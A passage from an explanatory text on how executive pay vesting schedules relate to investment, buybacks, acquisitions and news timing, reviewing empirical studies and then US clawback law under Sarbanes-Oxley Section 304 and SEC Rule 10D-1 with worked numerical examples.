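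Returns after repurchases and acquisitions were lower when more equity had vested. After repurchases, a one standard deviation increase in vesting was associated with returns, relative to the market, that were 0.44% lower in each of the first two years and 0.19% lower in the third. After acquisitions, they were about 0.25% lower in each of the first two years. Companies with more vesting also wrote off more of the goodwill from their acquisitions. Goodwill is the part of the purchase price above the fair value of the identifiable assets, and a write-off suggests that the buyer paid too much. In a draft of the same paper, Edmans, Fang and Huang (2019) estimated that one standard deviation more vesting added 0.93 percentage points to write-offs over four years, compared with an average of about 17% of the purchase price.

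Returns stayed low for years after the buybacks and acquisitions. They should have been higher if companies had bought back shares because they were cheap, or bought other businesses because they were good value. The low returns also imply that investors, unlike those in Stein's model, had overlooked the executive's reason to sell. Edmans and colleagues find this plausible because outsiders must piece together the vesting schedule from several filings, and most public attention goes to how much executives earn.

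In the 2019 draft, chief executives also sold about twice as many of their own shares in the two days after a repurchase announcement (0.011% of the company) as in the two days before it. Edmans and colleagues thought this was hard to explain if executives believed the shares were cheap, and suggested banning executives from selling for a short time after a repurchase.

### The corporate calendar

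Dittmann, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Equity-based compensation and the timing of share repurchases*, offer a simpler explanation for the link between vesting and repurchases. Companies usually stop trading in their own shares for some weeks before they announce results, a blackout period meant to avoid accusations of insider trading. When they resume buying, repurchases rise by 42% on average from the first month of a fiscal quarter to the second. Boards also tend to grant shares to the chief executive in the ten days after results. Since grants vest on their anniversaries, vesting falls in the same months as repurchases, even if nobody is trying to influence the share price.

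The researchers tested this on 2,377 American companies from 2006 to 2019. They found the same correlation between vesting and repurchases as earlier studies had, but it disappeared once they controlled for the month of each company's fiscal year and the number of blackout days. Edmans and colleagues had controlled for conditions common to all companies in a given month, but that does not remove a pattern tied to each company's own calendar.

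A company might move its results announcement to suit the chief executive, so controlling for blackouts could hide the behaviour being tested. Dittmann and colleagues therefore repeated their tests using blackout dates from three years earlier and got the same result. They also found that repurchases followed the calendar most closely at companies with strong governance, where a chief executive has least freedom to choose the timing. Companies were less likely to be buying back shares when their chief executives were selling. Where no blackout came before a repurchase announcement, executives sold as much before the announcement as after it.

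The two groups also disagree about later returns. Dittmann and colleagues found that repurchases that coincided with vesting or sales were followed by returns above the market's. This may be compatible with the results of Edmans and colleagues, who compared repurchases with more and less vesting. Companies that buy back shares often do well afterwards, and those with heavy vesting might do less well than the rest but still beat the market. Dittmann and colleagues also found that repurchase programmes did better than average when the chief executive sold shares in the first year, which is harder to reconcile with Edmans and colleagues' results. But chief executives choose when to sell, and may do so because the programme is going well.

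Other evidence also suggests that repurchases do no serious harm. Dittmann and colleagues report that Moore (2023) found more repurchases when vesting schedules predicted sales by the chief executive, but no damage to long-term value. They also cite Bargeron and Farrell (2021), who concluded that repurchases move the share price too little and too briefly for chief executives to benefit. On balance, the calendar better explains why repurchases and vesting coincide. Dittmann and colleagues did not test acquisitions, so the acquisition evidence against short vesting still stands, though it comes from a single study.

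### Good news in vesting months

An executive can also raise the share price without changing the business, by choosing when to announce good news. *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* (Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues, 2018) used scheduled vesting to predict the months in which chief executives would sell shares. In those months, companies released 20% more discretionary news, meaning news whose timing they could choose. The increase was all in positive news. Companies released less in the months just before and after, which suggests they had moved some announcements. The resulting rise in the share price was temporary.

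The number of extra announcements is small. In a 2014 draft by Edmans and colleagues, companies released 5% more discretionary news in vesting months than in the months before. Norli (2014), in comments that share the draft's title, calculated that a company with about one such announcement a month would release one extra every 20 vesting months. Norli suspected that some of these were early announcements, which would worry shareholders less than delayed ones. An executive who fears being accused of insider trading has a good reason to publish everything she knows before she sells.

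Norli also asked why investors would not learn to expect good news in vesting months and discount it. Part of the answer may be that vesting schedules are hard to reconstruct. According to Norli's summary of the draft's estimates, news that companies could not time was also scarcer in the months just before and after vesting, and the difference was larger than for discretionary news. The corporate calendar could again be the reason, since vesting peaks in the months when companies announce results.

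### How large the effect is

For one company, the effect on investment is modest. The figure of $1.8 million a year for the median company is one quarter's fall multiplied by four, but the estimates for the following quarters imply a total of about $1.1 million. The figure of 11% of average investment also seems too high. In the sample Edmans, Fang and Huang used in 2019, research and capital spending before depreciation came to about 2% of assets per quarter, or 8% a year. An annual fall of 0.2% of assets is about a fortieth of that.

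An average quarter's vesting is about a third of a standard deviation. If the effect on investment grows in proportion to the amount that vests, the median company would invest about $1.5 million less each year than if nothing vested. Across 2,043 companies of that size, a rough total is $3 billion a year, or 2% of their investment. Shareholders would lose much less, because the companies keep the money. If the abandoned projects had been worth 20% more than they cost, the loss would be about $600 million a year. The largest companies could add a good deal to these totals.

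The direct cost of badly timed repurchases also looks small. Suppose a company buys back $50 million of its shares, which then return about 1.1% less over three years than they would have if it had bought them when fewer executive shares were vesting. The company has overpaid the shareholders who sold by roughly $550,000. Acquisitions could matter more. At a company valued at $5 billion, a 0.5% shortfall in returns over two years would cost shareholders $25 million, if the acquisition caused it.

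Boards could reduce these effects fairly easily. In their study of investment, Edmans and colleagues suggest spreading vesting over the four quarters of the year, so that no single quarter matters as much to the executive, and scrutinizing her decisions more closely when a large award is about to vest. A longer vesting period alone would not remove the temptation, because the shares would still vest eventually.

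All these estimates compare quarters of heavy and light vesting at the same company, so they can miss persistent myopia. An executive whose awards all vest within two years might invest too little in every quarter. Her low spending would then be part of the company's baseline, and the estimated effect of vesting could be close to zero.

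## What happens when pay is made longer or shorter

Comparisons between quarters at one company can miss persistent myopia. To detect it, researchers have to compare companies that pay executives over different lengths of time, or find events that suddenly changed how long executives had to wait for their pay. For the first approach, they need a way to measure how long a pay package takes to pay out.

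### Measuring pay duration

Gopalan, Milbourn and colleagues (2014), in *Duration of Executive Compensation*, adapted a measure that investors use for bonds. They multiply the value of each part of a year's pay by the number of years until it vests, add up the results and divide by the value of the whole package. If v is the value of a part and t its wait in years,

pay duration = (v₁t₁ + v₂t₂ + …) / (v₁ + v₂ + …)

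Salary and bonus have a wait of zero. Suppose a chief executive receives $1 million in cash, $1 million in shares that vest in two years and $2 million in shares that vest in four. Her pay duration is (0 + 2 + 8)/4, or 2.5 years. If the $2 million in four-year shares instead vested in four equal yearly instalments, their average wait would be 2.5 years, and her pay duration would fall to 1.75 years.

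Gopalan and colleagues applied the formula to S&P 1500 companies from 2006 to 2009. The average pay duration was 1.44 years for chief executives and 1.22 years for all top executives in the data. In Olin Business School's *Establishing an Executive Pay Duration Measure*, a summary of the research, Gopalan contrasts these figures with the five to ten years a typical corporate project lasts. The gap is partly due to the formula, because about a fifth of the average chief executive's pay was cash, which counts as zero years however long she stays.

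The formula also assumes that executives sell their shares as soon as they vest, so it ignores retention periods and shares that executives choose to keep. In a draft, *The Optimal Duration of Executive Compensation*, Gopalan, Milbourn and colleagues (2012) tried a second version that covers everything an executive holds, including shares from earlier years. This version gave a duration of 0.46 years for chief executives and 0.61 for all top executives, which reversed the order. Chief executives had the shorter duration because they own more vested shares, which count as zero even if the owner means to keep them for a decade.

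### Who gets longer pay, and what goes with it

Pay duration is longer at companies with more research, more long-lived assets and better growth prospects, and shorter at riskier ones. Defence companies and utilities have some of the longest pay durations. Securities firms had the 11th longest of 48 industries in the 2012 draft, which surprised the researchers because many people had blamed short-term pay for the financial crisis. However, that ranking is based on only ten yearly pay packages.

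Gopalan and colleagues then looked for signs of myopia in company accounts. Profit differs from cash flow because accountants make adjustments, called accruals, for items such as sales that customers have not yet paid for. A manager who is optimistic about whether those customers will pay can report more profit this year, at the expense of later years. The researchers estimated each company's normal level of accruals from its size, growth and assets, and treated the rest as a possible sign of manipulation. In the 2012 draft, they found that an increase of about one year in a chief executive's pay duration was associated with 8% less in abnormal accruals that raise profit, but no clear difference in those that lower it. The relationship was stronger at small and young companies, whose accounts outsiders probably examine less closely.

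This is only a correlation. Before the researchers adjusted for size, growth, risk and other differences, companies whose pay took longer to vest had *higher* abnormal accruals. The result depends on whether they adjusted for the right things. A risky company may have erratic accruals and also use pay that vests sooner to spare its executives some of the risk. A chief executive who plans to flatter next year's profit may also negotiate for pay that vests soon. Edmans and colleagues used vesting dates instead of duration because duration depends partly on the current year's grants.

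Gopalan and colleagues tried to deal with this by predicting each chief executive's pay duration partly from that of other chief executives in the same city. Boards may copy the vesting schedules of nearby companies, but those schedules should not directly affect a company's own accounting. With this method, the estimated effect of shorter pay duration was larger. But companies in the same city may also share auditors, lawyers and a local economy, any of which could affect their accounts.

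### An accounting rule that shortened the wait

Stronger evidence comes from hundreds of boards that shortened vesting for reasons that had little to do with investment. American companies could once grant most options without deducting any cost from their profits. In December 2004 the country's accounting standard-setter adopted a rule, FAS 123-R, that required them to record the estimated value of options as an expense. The rule also applied to options granted earlier that had not vested when it took effect. Companies could avoid the expense on these older options by letting them vest before then.

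*Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, by Ladika and Sautner, describes 723 companies that let executives exercise their options earlier than planned. An executive who had expected to wait until 2007 could exercise hers in 2005. The change reduced the chief executives' incentives from unvested equity by 78%, the largest fall at these companies in ten years.

Comparing these companies directly with others would be unreliable, because fast-growing companies grant more options, so they had more to gain from accelerating them, and they also invest differently. Ladika and Sautner therefore used the date on which the rule took effect for each company, which was the start of its first financial year beginning after 15 June 2005. A company whose year ended on 30 June had to start recording the expense in July 2005, while one whose year ended on 31 May could wait eleven months longer, until June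 2006. The year-end is an administrative choice that most companies had made long before the rule.

Companies with year-ends from June to December were much more likely to accelerate options in 2005, and those with earlier year-ends were more likely to do so in 2006. Ladika and Sautner tested whether investment also fell first at the companies with later year-ends. They used the year-end as an instrumental variable, meaning that it affects the decision to accelerate options but should have no other connection with investment.

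Researchers found that chief executives cut both research and capital spending after their options vested early. Total investment fell by $14 million at the median company that accelerated vesting, and the cuts were larger where the chief executive's wait to vest had shortened more. These companies soon reported higher profits and beat analysts' forecasts more often, and their share prices rose temporarily. Over the next year, their chief executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the shares they received.

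The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In a draft of the study, Ladika and Sautner (2014) estimated that capital spending fell by only $3 million at the median company, and the fall in research spending was not statistically significant. They also found the cuts only at companies with little competition, which is consistent with myopia, since a company with strong rivals would soon suffer for neglecting its business. Companies that accelerated options lagged the stock market by about 14% over the next two years, after adjusting for risk. But that comparison does not use the year-ends, so it may reflect the kind of company that accelerated.

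### Which companies chose to accelerate

Thousands of companies faced the same rule and left their vesting schedules alone. Choudhary, Rajgopal and Venkatachalam (2006), in *Accelerated Vesting of Employee Stock Options in Anticipation of FAS 123-R*, compared 355 companies that accelerated options with 665 that did not. Companies were more likely to accelerate if it would save them a larger expense or if their top five executives held a greater share of the options. They were less likely to do so if their owners included large shareholders or public pension funds. The accelerating companies' share prices fell about 1% on average, relative to the market, in the five days around the announcement. In the published version, Choudhary and colleagues (2009) added that share prices tended to fall before the new vesting dates and rise after them, which suggests that some companies may have backdated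 those dates.

Using year-ends prevents these differences from creating a false effect, but the estimate applies only to companies for which the deadline decided whether to accelerate. The effect at other companies could have been larger or smaller. Boards with the most valuable long-term projects may have refused to accelerate because they feared it would make executives short-sighted, and the effect at those companies could have been larger. Companies with watchful shareholders also tended to refuse, and the effect there could have been smaller because their executives might have found it harder to cut investment.

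The method also has a possible flaw, because a company's year-end determined both when it had to start recording the cost of new options and when the old ones had to vest. *Limited Attention to Detail in Financial Markets* (Cronqvist, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) found that analysts and investors marked companies down when the new expense reduced their reported profits, even though the underlying business had not changed. Executives might have cut investment to make up for the lower profits, regardless of when their options vested. But most companies' financial years end in December, so their new expense began only in January 2006. It could explain cuts in 2005 at those companies only if executives acted in advance.

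It is also unclear how much the executives gained, because only 65 of the 355 companies that Choudhary and colleagues studied reported accelerating any options that were already worth exercising. The others mostly accelerated options whose exercise price was above the share price. The jump in exercises over the following year suggests that many of the accelerated options became valuable. Options that were just short of profitable may even have given executives the strongest reason to push up the share price.

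### Close votes on longer pay

No comparable rule has forced American companies to lengthen executives' pay, but shareholders often ask them to. Flammer and Bansal (2017), in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, collected 808 shareholder proposals for more long-term executive pay that came to a vote between 1997 and 2012. More than half received less than 30% of the vote, but one at the telecoms equipment maker Lucent passed with 50.1% in February 2005.

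Companies where such a proposal passes easily probably differ in many ways from those where it fails easily. They may have angrier shareholders or worse results. But a company where it passes with 50.1% should be much like one where it fails with 49.9%, because a few votes could have changed the outcome. If the two groups then develop differently, the vote is the likely cause. Researchers using this method, called regression discontinuity, can compare only the close votes. They can also use all the votes, fit one curve to company outcomes below 50% support and another to those above, and measure the jump between the curves at the threshold.

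Flammer and Bansal did both. The table shows how much better shares did on the day of the vote at companies that passed a proposal than at companies that rejected one. The ranges are approximate and based on the study's standard errors.

| Votes compared | Number | Difference in return | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 points of the threshold | 152 | 0.7% | −0.1% to 1.5% |
| Within 5 points | 65 | 1.4% | 0.1% to 2.7% |
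| Within 2.5 points | 19 | 2.3% | −0.4% to 4.9% |
| All votes, with fitted curves | 808 | 1.1% | 0.4% to 1.9% |

The companies also increased research spending by about 0.4% of assets, roughly a tenth of its average level, and kept it higher for at least four years. Two to four years after the vote, they filed about 3% more patents. More of these patents were among either the most or the least cited in their field, and more built on ideas the company had not used before. This is what one would expect if executives had become more willing to try things that might fail.

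Operating profit fell by 0.3% of assets in the year of the vote and was 0.4% higher the next year, but both changes were small enough to be chance. It was 0.9% higher over the three years after that. This pattern fits an investment that costs money first and pays later, but Flammer and Bansal point out that they cannot tell whether the extra research produced the extra profit. Two to four years is quick for research to pay off, so some of the gain may have come from elsewhere.

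The long-run profit estimate is also surprisingly large. For a company with the study's median assets of $22 billion, it amounts to about $200 million a year. Yet the rise in the share price on the day of the vote was worth only about $160 million at the median market value of $14 billion. Investors may have doubted that the board would act, because these votes are not binding, or they may have greatly underestimated the benefit. It is also quite possible that the profit estimate is too high, since it only just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance.

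The study's main weakness is its small number of close votes. Flammer and Bansal found no significant differences beforehand between companies on either side of the threshold, but with only 65 companies, their test could have missed one group being twice the size of the other by market value. The fitted curves use all 808 votes, including landslide defeats, to estimate what happens at 50%, which works only if the curves have the right shape.

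Flammer and Bansal also could not see which boards carried out the proposals, although they found that chief executives' long-term pay rose substantially after proposals passed. They counted restricted shares, restricted options and payments from long-term incentive plans, many of which have performance targets. The study is therefore better evidence about giving executives more long-term pay than about whether a five-year wait is better than a three-year one. Boards may also have taken a narrow win as a sign that shareholders were restless, and changed their behaviour for that reason rather than because of the pay.

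The companies in the study were more than seven times larger than other listed companies, so the results may not carry over to small ones. Flammer and Bansal argue that executives without short-term incentives would make too little effort in the short run, and that companies need a balance of short-term and long-term incentives.

### Unvested shares also keep executives in their jobs

In 2013 Angela Ahrendts, chief executive of the fashion company Burberry, announced that she was leaving to join Apple. She stayed for most of another year, until an £8 million share award vested. Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2015) describe her case in a draft of their research on retention. It illustrates that an executive who would forfeit her awards by resigning has a reason to stay, whether or not she cares about the company's distant future.

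The FAS 123-R episode removed that reason to stay for hundreds of executives at once. Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018), in *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, used the same year-end method to see how many of them left. Accelerated options vested 19 months earlier on average, which let a departing chief executive keep an extra $0.8 million in options, about a year's worth of equity pay. A one standard deviation increase in the share of options accelerated raised the yearly rate of voluntary departures among chief executives from 5% to 21%.

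Some of these executives would probably have left a little later anyway. According to the 2015 draft, departures at the first group of companies fell back a year after they jumped, just as they were rising at the second group. The draft also gives evidence that the departures were not disguised dismissals or planned retirements. Departures increased among young chief executives, recent appointees and those with very good results, while outside directors, who held few unvested awards, left no more often than before.

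Share prices fell by 1.5% around the announcements of the departures, an average loss of $29 million, and the companies took 106 days longer to find a permanent successor than other companies whose chief executives had left. They also paid newly hired chief executives 32% more than similar companies that had lost nobody, and raised the pay of remaining executives by 11%. The boards' choice may still have been reasonable, since the 2015 draft estimates the expected loss from departures at $5 million per company, whereas missing a profit forecast could have cost more than $20 million. But the boards did not promptly replace the unvested awards that had given their executives a reason to stay, which suggests that some boards had not foreseen the problem.

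Most awards encourage executives both to stay and to think long term, but a company can encourage one without the other. An executive who is promised $2 million in cash in three years if she is still employed has a strong reason to stay but little reason to care what the shares will be worth in ten years. If the company instead gives her $2 million of shares that she may not sell for ten years but keeps even if she resigns, she has a reason to care about the share price but no financial reason to stay.

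A chief executive who can suddenly afford to leave may start planning to, and so have less interest in projects that will take years. Part of the fall in investment that the study found may therefore have come from executives who were already looking for another job. Flammer and Bansal found little sign that chief executives left more often after a vote, so their results don't have this complication.

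Forfeiture can also make an executive less patient if she fears dismissal, as in Laux's model. A longer vesting period then has two opposing effects on her time horizon, and the studies above measure only the combined result.

### Shares locked for many years

One response is to stop relying on forfeiture and give executives plain shares that they own immediately but may not sell for a long time, even after they leave. Bebchuk and Fried's early proposal, for example, was a fixed ten-year retention period. The shares carry no performance targets, so executives cannot gain by manipulating figures to meet them.

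A longer lock reduces the fraction of her stake that a chief executive can sell each year. Suppose she receives the same number of shares every year and must hold each grant for ten years. Once the scheme is fully running, she holds ten grants and can sell one a year. In the earlier example, cutting the research programme paid off only if she could sell more than a third of her stake before investors learned of the damage. With a ten-year lock, the damage would have to stay hidden for four years. With a three-year lock, she could sell a third of her stake every year, so two years would be enough.

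The pay duration formula would capture none of this, because it counts shares that vest immediately as having zero duration, even if executives can't sell them for years. If a company replaced three-year vesting with immediate vesting and a ten-year lock on sales, its executives' pay would appear to have become shorter.

Critics of long locks can argue that executives want extra pay for bearing the risk. If an executive values a share locked for ten years at 70% of its market price, the company must give her $1.43 million of shares for her to value them at $1 million. Shareholders gain only if the lock improves her decisions enough to earn them more than the extra $430,000.

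An executive with most of her wealth locked up may also avoid risks that shareholders would like her to take. Gopalan and colleagues modelled this trade-off in their 2012 draft. Their model supports a mixture of short-term and long-term pay and predicts shorter-term pay at riskier companies, which matches the data. A ten-year lock on most of an executive's pay might therefore suit a utility better than a young software company.

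Another objection to locked shares is that executives keep them when they resign, so a company that relied on them entirely would lose the retention effect that unvested options had before 2005. It could add a smaller award that executives forfeit if they leave within, say, three years. That would cost extra, but it would let the board choose how much to spend on retaining an executive and how much on lengthening her time horizon.

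Predictions of how much locks this long would change behaviour rest largely on theory. The accounting rule removed a wait that averaged 19 months, and the close votes concerned the amount of long-term pay more than its length, so neither shows whether adding a tenth year to a lock is worthwhile. Thakor, one of Gopalan's co-authors, suggests in Olin Business School's summary that the wait should match the work. An executive in charge of a telephone company's transmission network, where an investment may take 15 years to pay for itself, would then wait longer for pay than one who runs a consumer electronics business.

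## Clawback law in the United States, from misconduct to no-fault recovery

American law can make executives repay cash bonuses they collected on figures that turn out to be wrong, a problem that a long lock on share sales doesn't address. Congress first required repayment in 2002, after accounting scandals at the energy trader Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, but only if someone had committed misconduct. Since 2023, a second set of rules has made companies recover excess pay after an accounting error even when nobody did anything wrong.

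### Section 304: repayment after misconduct

Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act applies when a company has to restate its accounts because misconduct led to a material breach of financial reporting rules, meaning one that would matter to a reasonable investor. Only the chief executive and the chief financial officer have to repay. They owe the company any bonus, other incentive pay or pay in shares they received in the 12 months after it first published the faulty accounts, plus any profit from selling its shares in those months.

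Suppose a company publishes false results for 2025 on 10 February 2026. If it pays the chief executive a bonus in March, she must repay all of it, including the part she would have earned on correct figures. She must also hand over the profit on any shares she sells in November. If she waits until March 2027 to sell, she keeps the profit, even if the false results still inflate the share price.

Money recovered under Section 304 goes to the company, but only the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can sue for it, not the company or its shareholders. A federal appeals court reached this conclusion in *In re Digimarc* (2008), partly because Congress had expressly allowed private lawsuits under a nearby section of the same Act but not under Section 304. In *Cohen v. Viray* (2010), another appeals court rejected a settlement in which DHB Industries would have covered its former executives'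 debts under Section 304, which would in effect have left shareholders repaying themselves.

The SEC has used this power sparingly. Its first Section 304 settlement with an individual came in December 2007, more than five years after the Act passed. William McGuire, former chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealth, agreed to give up $468 million over backdated stock options, most of it as repayment under Section 304. In 2009 the SEC went further and sued Maynard Jenkins, former chief executive of the car parts retailer CSK Auto, without accusing him of taking part in the company's accounting fraud. It sought more than $4 million and settled for $2.8 million in 2011. That year Ian McCarthy of the housebuilder Beazer Homes, who was also not charged with misconduct, agreed to return about $6.5 million.

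These settlements left it unclear whether the SEC was reading the law correctly. In 2016, the federal appeals court for the western states agreed with the SEC's reading in *U.S. SEC v. Jensen*. The SEC had accused the chief executive and the finance chief of Basin Water, a water treatment company, of reporting revenue that it had not earned. The court held that Section 304 applies to such officers even if someone else at the company committed the misconduct. The law firm note *Ninth Circuit Issues SOX Opinion*, from Davis Polk, describes this as the first appeals court ruling to endorse the SEC's interpretation. The trial judge had cleared both men without a jury, and the appeals court sent the case back for a jury trial without ordering either man to repay anything.

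After *Jensen*, an innocent chief executive could lose a year's incentive pay because of a subordinate's fraud. But the SEC still had to consider the case worth bringing and prove that someone had committed misconduct.

### Section 954 and Rule 10D-1: repayment after an error

Section 954 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, dropped the misconduct requirement. It required the SEC to make stock exchanges refuse to list any company without a policy for recovering excess incentive pay after a restatement. The SEC proposed a rule in 2015, reopened it for comment in 2021 and 2022, and adopted Rule 10D-1 in October 2022 by three votes to two (WorldatWork, *SEC Adopts Executive Compensation Clawback Rules*). The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq then wrote their own standards to match, and listed companies had to have a policy in place by 1 December 2023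 (Trotter 2025, *Is the SEC Clawback Rule Unlawful?*).

The company must now recover the money itself, so recovery no longer depends on the SEC deciding to sue. The exchange can delist a company that doesn't comply, but this is an awkward penalty because it would hurt the shareholders the rule is meant to protect.

Rule 10D-1 covers many more people than Section 304. Those covered include the president, the finance chief, the chief accountant, the heads of the main business units and anyone else who makes policy for the company. Former officers must also repay if they held such a post at any time during the award's performance period. When the SEC adopted the rule in *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022), it accepted that some of these officers would have had no direct role in the error.

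The company must look back over the last three financial years it completed before the date it needed to prepare a restatement. That date is when its directors or managers concluded that the accounts needed restating, or reasonably should have, so they can't shift the three-year period by delaying the paperwork. A company whose financial year is the calendar year can recover a bonus for 2025 if the need for a restatement arises by the end of 2028.

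### A bonus of $1 million on the wrong profit

Suppose a chief executive's bonus is 2% of operating income above $100 million. The company reports operating income of $150 million for 2025, so it pays her 2% of $50 million, or $1 million. In 2027 it discovers that it counted some sales too early and restates the figure to $130 million. Her bonus on that figure would have been 2% of $30 million, or $600,000. She must return the $400,000 difference, no matter who made the mistake.

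The head of manufacturing gets a bonus of 0.5% of the same measure. Her bonus falls from $250,000 to $150,000, so she has to return $100,000 even though she had nothing to do with recording sales.

The company calculates both debts before tax. If the chief executive paid tax at 40%, she kept $240,000 of the extra $400,000 but owes the full amount. She has to ask the tax authorities for the other $160,000, and she may not get all of it back.

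Section 304 could treat the same restatement very differently. Suppose that in the 12 months after the company published its 2025 results, the chief executive also received $2 million of time-vesting shares and made a $500,000 profit selling other shares.

| Cause of the error | What she could owe under Section 304 | What she owes under Rule 10D-1 |
|---|---|---|
| An honest mistake | Nothing | $400,000 |
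| A subordinate's fraud, which she knew nothing about | $3.5 million, if the SEC sues and wins | $400,000 |
| Her own fraud | $3.5 million, if the SEC sues and wins | $400,000 |

Rule 10D-1 therefore applies more often than Section 304 but usually recovers less. It recovers only the overpayment, while Section 304 can require an executive to repay far more than she gained from the error. Congress left Section 304 in force, and money that an executive repays under it counts towards what she owes under Rule 10D-1.

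The calculation is harder when an award depends on the share price. Suppose 10,000 performance shares vest because the price reached $52, above a target of $50. After a restatement, the company has to estimate what the price would have been if investors had known the true profit. The executive keeps all the shares if the estimate is $51 and loses them all if it is $47. The rule requires a reasonable estimate and records showing how the company made it, but two reasonable estimates could easily fall on opposite sides of $50.

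### Material and lesser restatements

Accountants distinguish two kinds of restatement. A "Big R" restatement corrects an error that was material to accounts the company has already published, so the company has to reissue them and warn investors not to rely on the old ones. A "little r" restatement corrects an error that was too small to be material in any past year but has built up over time. This year's accounts would be materially wrong if the company left the error uncorrected or corrected all of it this year, so it adjusts the earlier years' figures when it next publishes them.

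The company in the bonus example might understate a cost by $4 million a year for four years and find the mistake during the fifth. Each year's error is less than 3% of an operating income of $150 million, so the company might well judge it immaterial. But charging the whole $16 million to the fifth year would distort that year's income by more than 10%, so the company revises the earlier years with a "little r" restatement.

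Rule 10D-1 requires recovery after both kinds of restatement. The chief executive's bonus was too high by 2% of $4 million, or $80,000, in each of the four years. The look-back covers only the last three, so she returns $240,000 and keeps the $80,000 from the first year. The SEC illustrated little r restatements with a company that had recorded too much expense each year. Correcting that error would raise past profits, so nobody would have to repay anything.

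The SEC included the smaller corrections because, if only Big R restatements triggered repayment, executives would have a reason to argue that an error was immaterial. Mondaq's *SEC adopts final rules on compensation clawbacks* quotes an analysis by the agency's economists, who thought covering both kinds would reduce this incentive.

### Narrow exceptions

A board can choose how to collect the money, for example by accepting cash or canceling unvested awards. It can decline to collect only in three situations, and independent directors must make that decision.

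- The company has tried to recover the money, and paying outsiders such as lawyers to enforce the claim would cost more than the amount at stake.
- Recovery would break a law of the company's home country that was already in force when the SEC published the rule in November 2022.
- Recovery would probably cause a pension plan for the company's ordinary employees to lose its favourable tax status.

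Only direct payments to outsiders count as costs. A board can't give up the $400,000 on the grounds that a lawsuit would distract managers, upset a valued colleague or take years. If it expects to pay lawyers $350,000, it still has to pursue the claim, even though shareholders would gain only $50,000.

The company also may not reimburse its executives for the loss or pay for insurance against it, though an executive may buy such insurance with her own money. Without this ban, a company could recover $400,000 from an executive and then return it, much as DHB Industries had tried to do under Section 304. Raising her salary in later years to make up for the loss would be harder to police, since the company could give another reason for the raise.

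### What the rule leaves out

Rule 10D-1 applies only to pay that depends at least partly on a financial measure, such as profit, revenue, the share price or shareholder return. It does not cover salary, bonuses for meeting nonfinancial goals (such as opening a certain number of stores), or shares and options that vest with time alone.

The last exclusion is large. In FW Cook's figures for big American companies, restricted shares and options made up 39% of the value of chief executives' long-term awards, and most such awards vest with time. False profits raise the value of these shares too. Suppose an executive sells 50,000 time-vested shares at $52 when accurate accounts would have put the price at $47. She makes an extra $250,000 at the buyers' expense. Rule 10D-1 lets her keep it, although Section 304 might not if there was misconduct and she sold within the 12 months.

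The rule also does not cover bad decisions that the company has accounted for correctly. Under the same bonus formula, the drug company chief executive who cut $50 million from research would earn an extra $1 million. She would keep it even after the missing drugs began to hurt the company, because the old accounts were accurate and would not need restating. The same applies to a failed acquisition. When a company writes off goodwill because a business it bought has disappointed, it records a new loss, and the profits it reported earlier remain correct.

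Rule 10D-1 therefore lengthens an executive's time horizon only narrowly. It gives her a reason to care for about three years whether this year's accounts will have to be restated, but no new reason to care how this year's decisions turn out. It may even make harmful cuts more attractive, because an executive who needs another $20 million of profit risks a clawback if she fabricates it but not if she cuts the research budget to get it.

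Even against false accounting, recovering only the excess is a weak deterrent. Suppose the chief executive in the example considers inflating income by $20 million to gain $400,000, and there is a 30% chance that the company will have to restate within the look-back period. She repays $120,000 on average and still expects to come out $280,000 ahead. At any chance of discovery below 100%, the rule alone leaves her with an expected profit, apart from the tax she might lose. Under Section 304 she could lose $3.5 million, so the scheme stops paying once the chance of having to repay exceeds about 11%. (A real executive would also have to fear dismissal, fines and prison, which probably matter much more to her than either clawback.)

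The newer rule may do more to discourage carelessness. Before it, an executive usually kept the extra bonus from an honest mistake, so she had little financial reason to look for errors in her own favour. Now she has to return the pre-tax amount and go through an unpleasant dispute. The SEC expects this to make officers put more effort into getting the accounts right, and cites the study by Erkens and colleagues, among others, as evidence that strong clawbacks improve financial reporting.

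### Whether innocent executives should have to repay

The case for no-fault recovery starts from the employment contract. A company that promises an executive 2% of income above $100 million owes her $600,000 when income is $130 million. If it pays her $1 million by mistake, she was never owed the extra $400,000, whether or not she caused the mistake, just as she would not be owed an overpayment caused by a payroll typo. The Senate committee behind Section 954 took this view, writing in its report that letting executives keep such pay was "unfair to shareholders".

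In *Excess-Pay Clawbacks* (2011), Jesse Fried and Nitzan Shilon made the fullest argument for requiring companies to recover excess pay whether or not anyone misbehaved. They argued that the chance to keep such pay gives executives a reason to inflate results. They also found that, before Dodd-Frank, hardly any S&P 500 company had a policy that obliged its directors to recover excess pay without proof of misconduct. Directors who work closely with a chief executive may not want to accuse her of misconduct, and a no-fault rule lets them recover the pay without doing so.

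No-fault recovery is also cheaper. The company can usually work out what the bonus should have been with arithmetic, and it doesn't have to investigate who knew what. Such investigations can take years and cost more than the bonus.

The objection that this is unfair to innocent executives has some force. The head of manufacturing in the example may have paid tax on her $100,000 and spent it in good faith on a house two years ago. If she had known that her real bonus was $150,000, she might have taken a job elsewhere. Rule 10D-1 is also one-sided, because it does not require the company to pay her the bonus she missed if a restatement shows that income was higher than reported. A rule meant only to make pay match the true figures would require that too.

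These complaints mostly concern tax, timing and symmetry, and Congress or individual companies could address them without bringing back a misconduct test. A company may, for example, promise executives that it will make up any underpayment. Executives may still ask for higher pay, or for more of it as salary, in return for the risk of a clawback. If they do, shareholders pay for at least part of their own protection.

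Rigidity is a stronger objection. The rule sets no minimum amount, and it treats an executive who hid an error the same as one who found and reported it. A board that wants to encourage reporting might prefer to let the second executive keep some of her bonus. The SEC left boards little discretion because Congress's goal was simple. Commissioner Crenshaw (2022) defended the design as a way to hold both executives and companies accountable. Few companies had strict policies before 2010, which suggests that boards with more discretion would often have done nothing.

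The SEC applied the rule to almost every listed company, including small ones, foreign ones and those that list only debt. Fried supported no-fault recovery but thought this went too far. According to the SEC, he suggested in comments on the proposal that companies with a controlling shareholder might not need the rule. An owner who can raise an executive's pay or fire her already has far more influence over her than a possible clawback would have. The SEC replied that such companies also have minority shareholders, who should not have to go to court to be confident in the accounts.

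### Whether the SEC exceeded its authority

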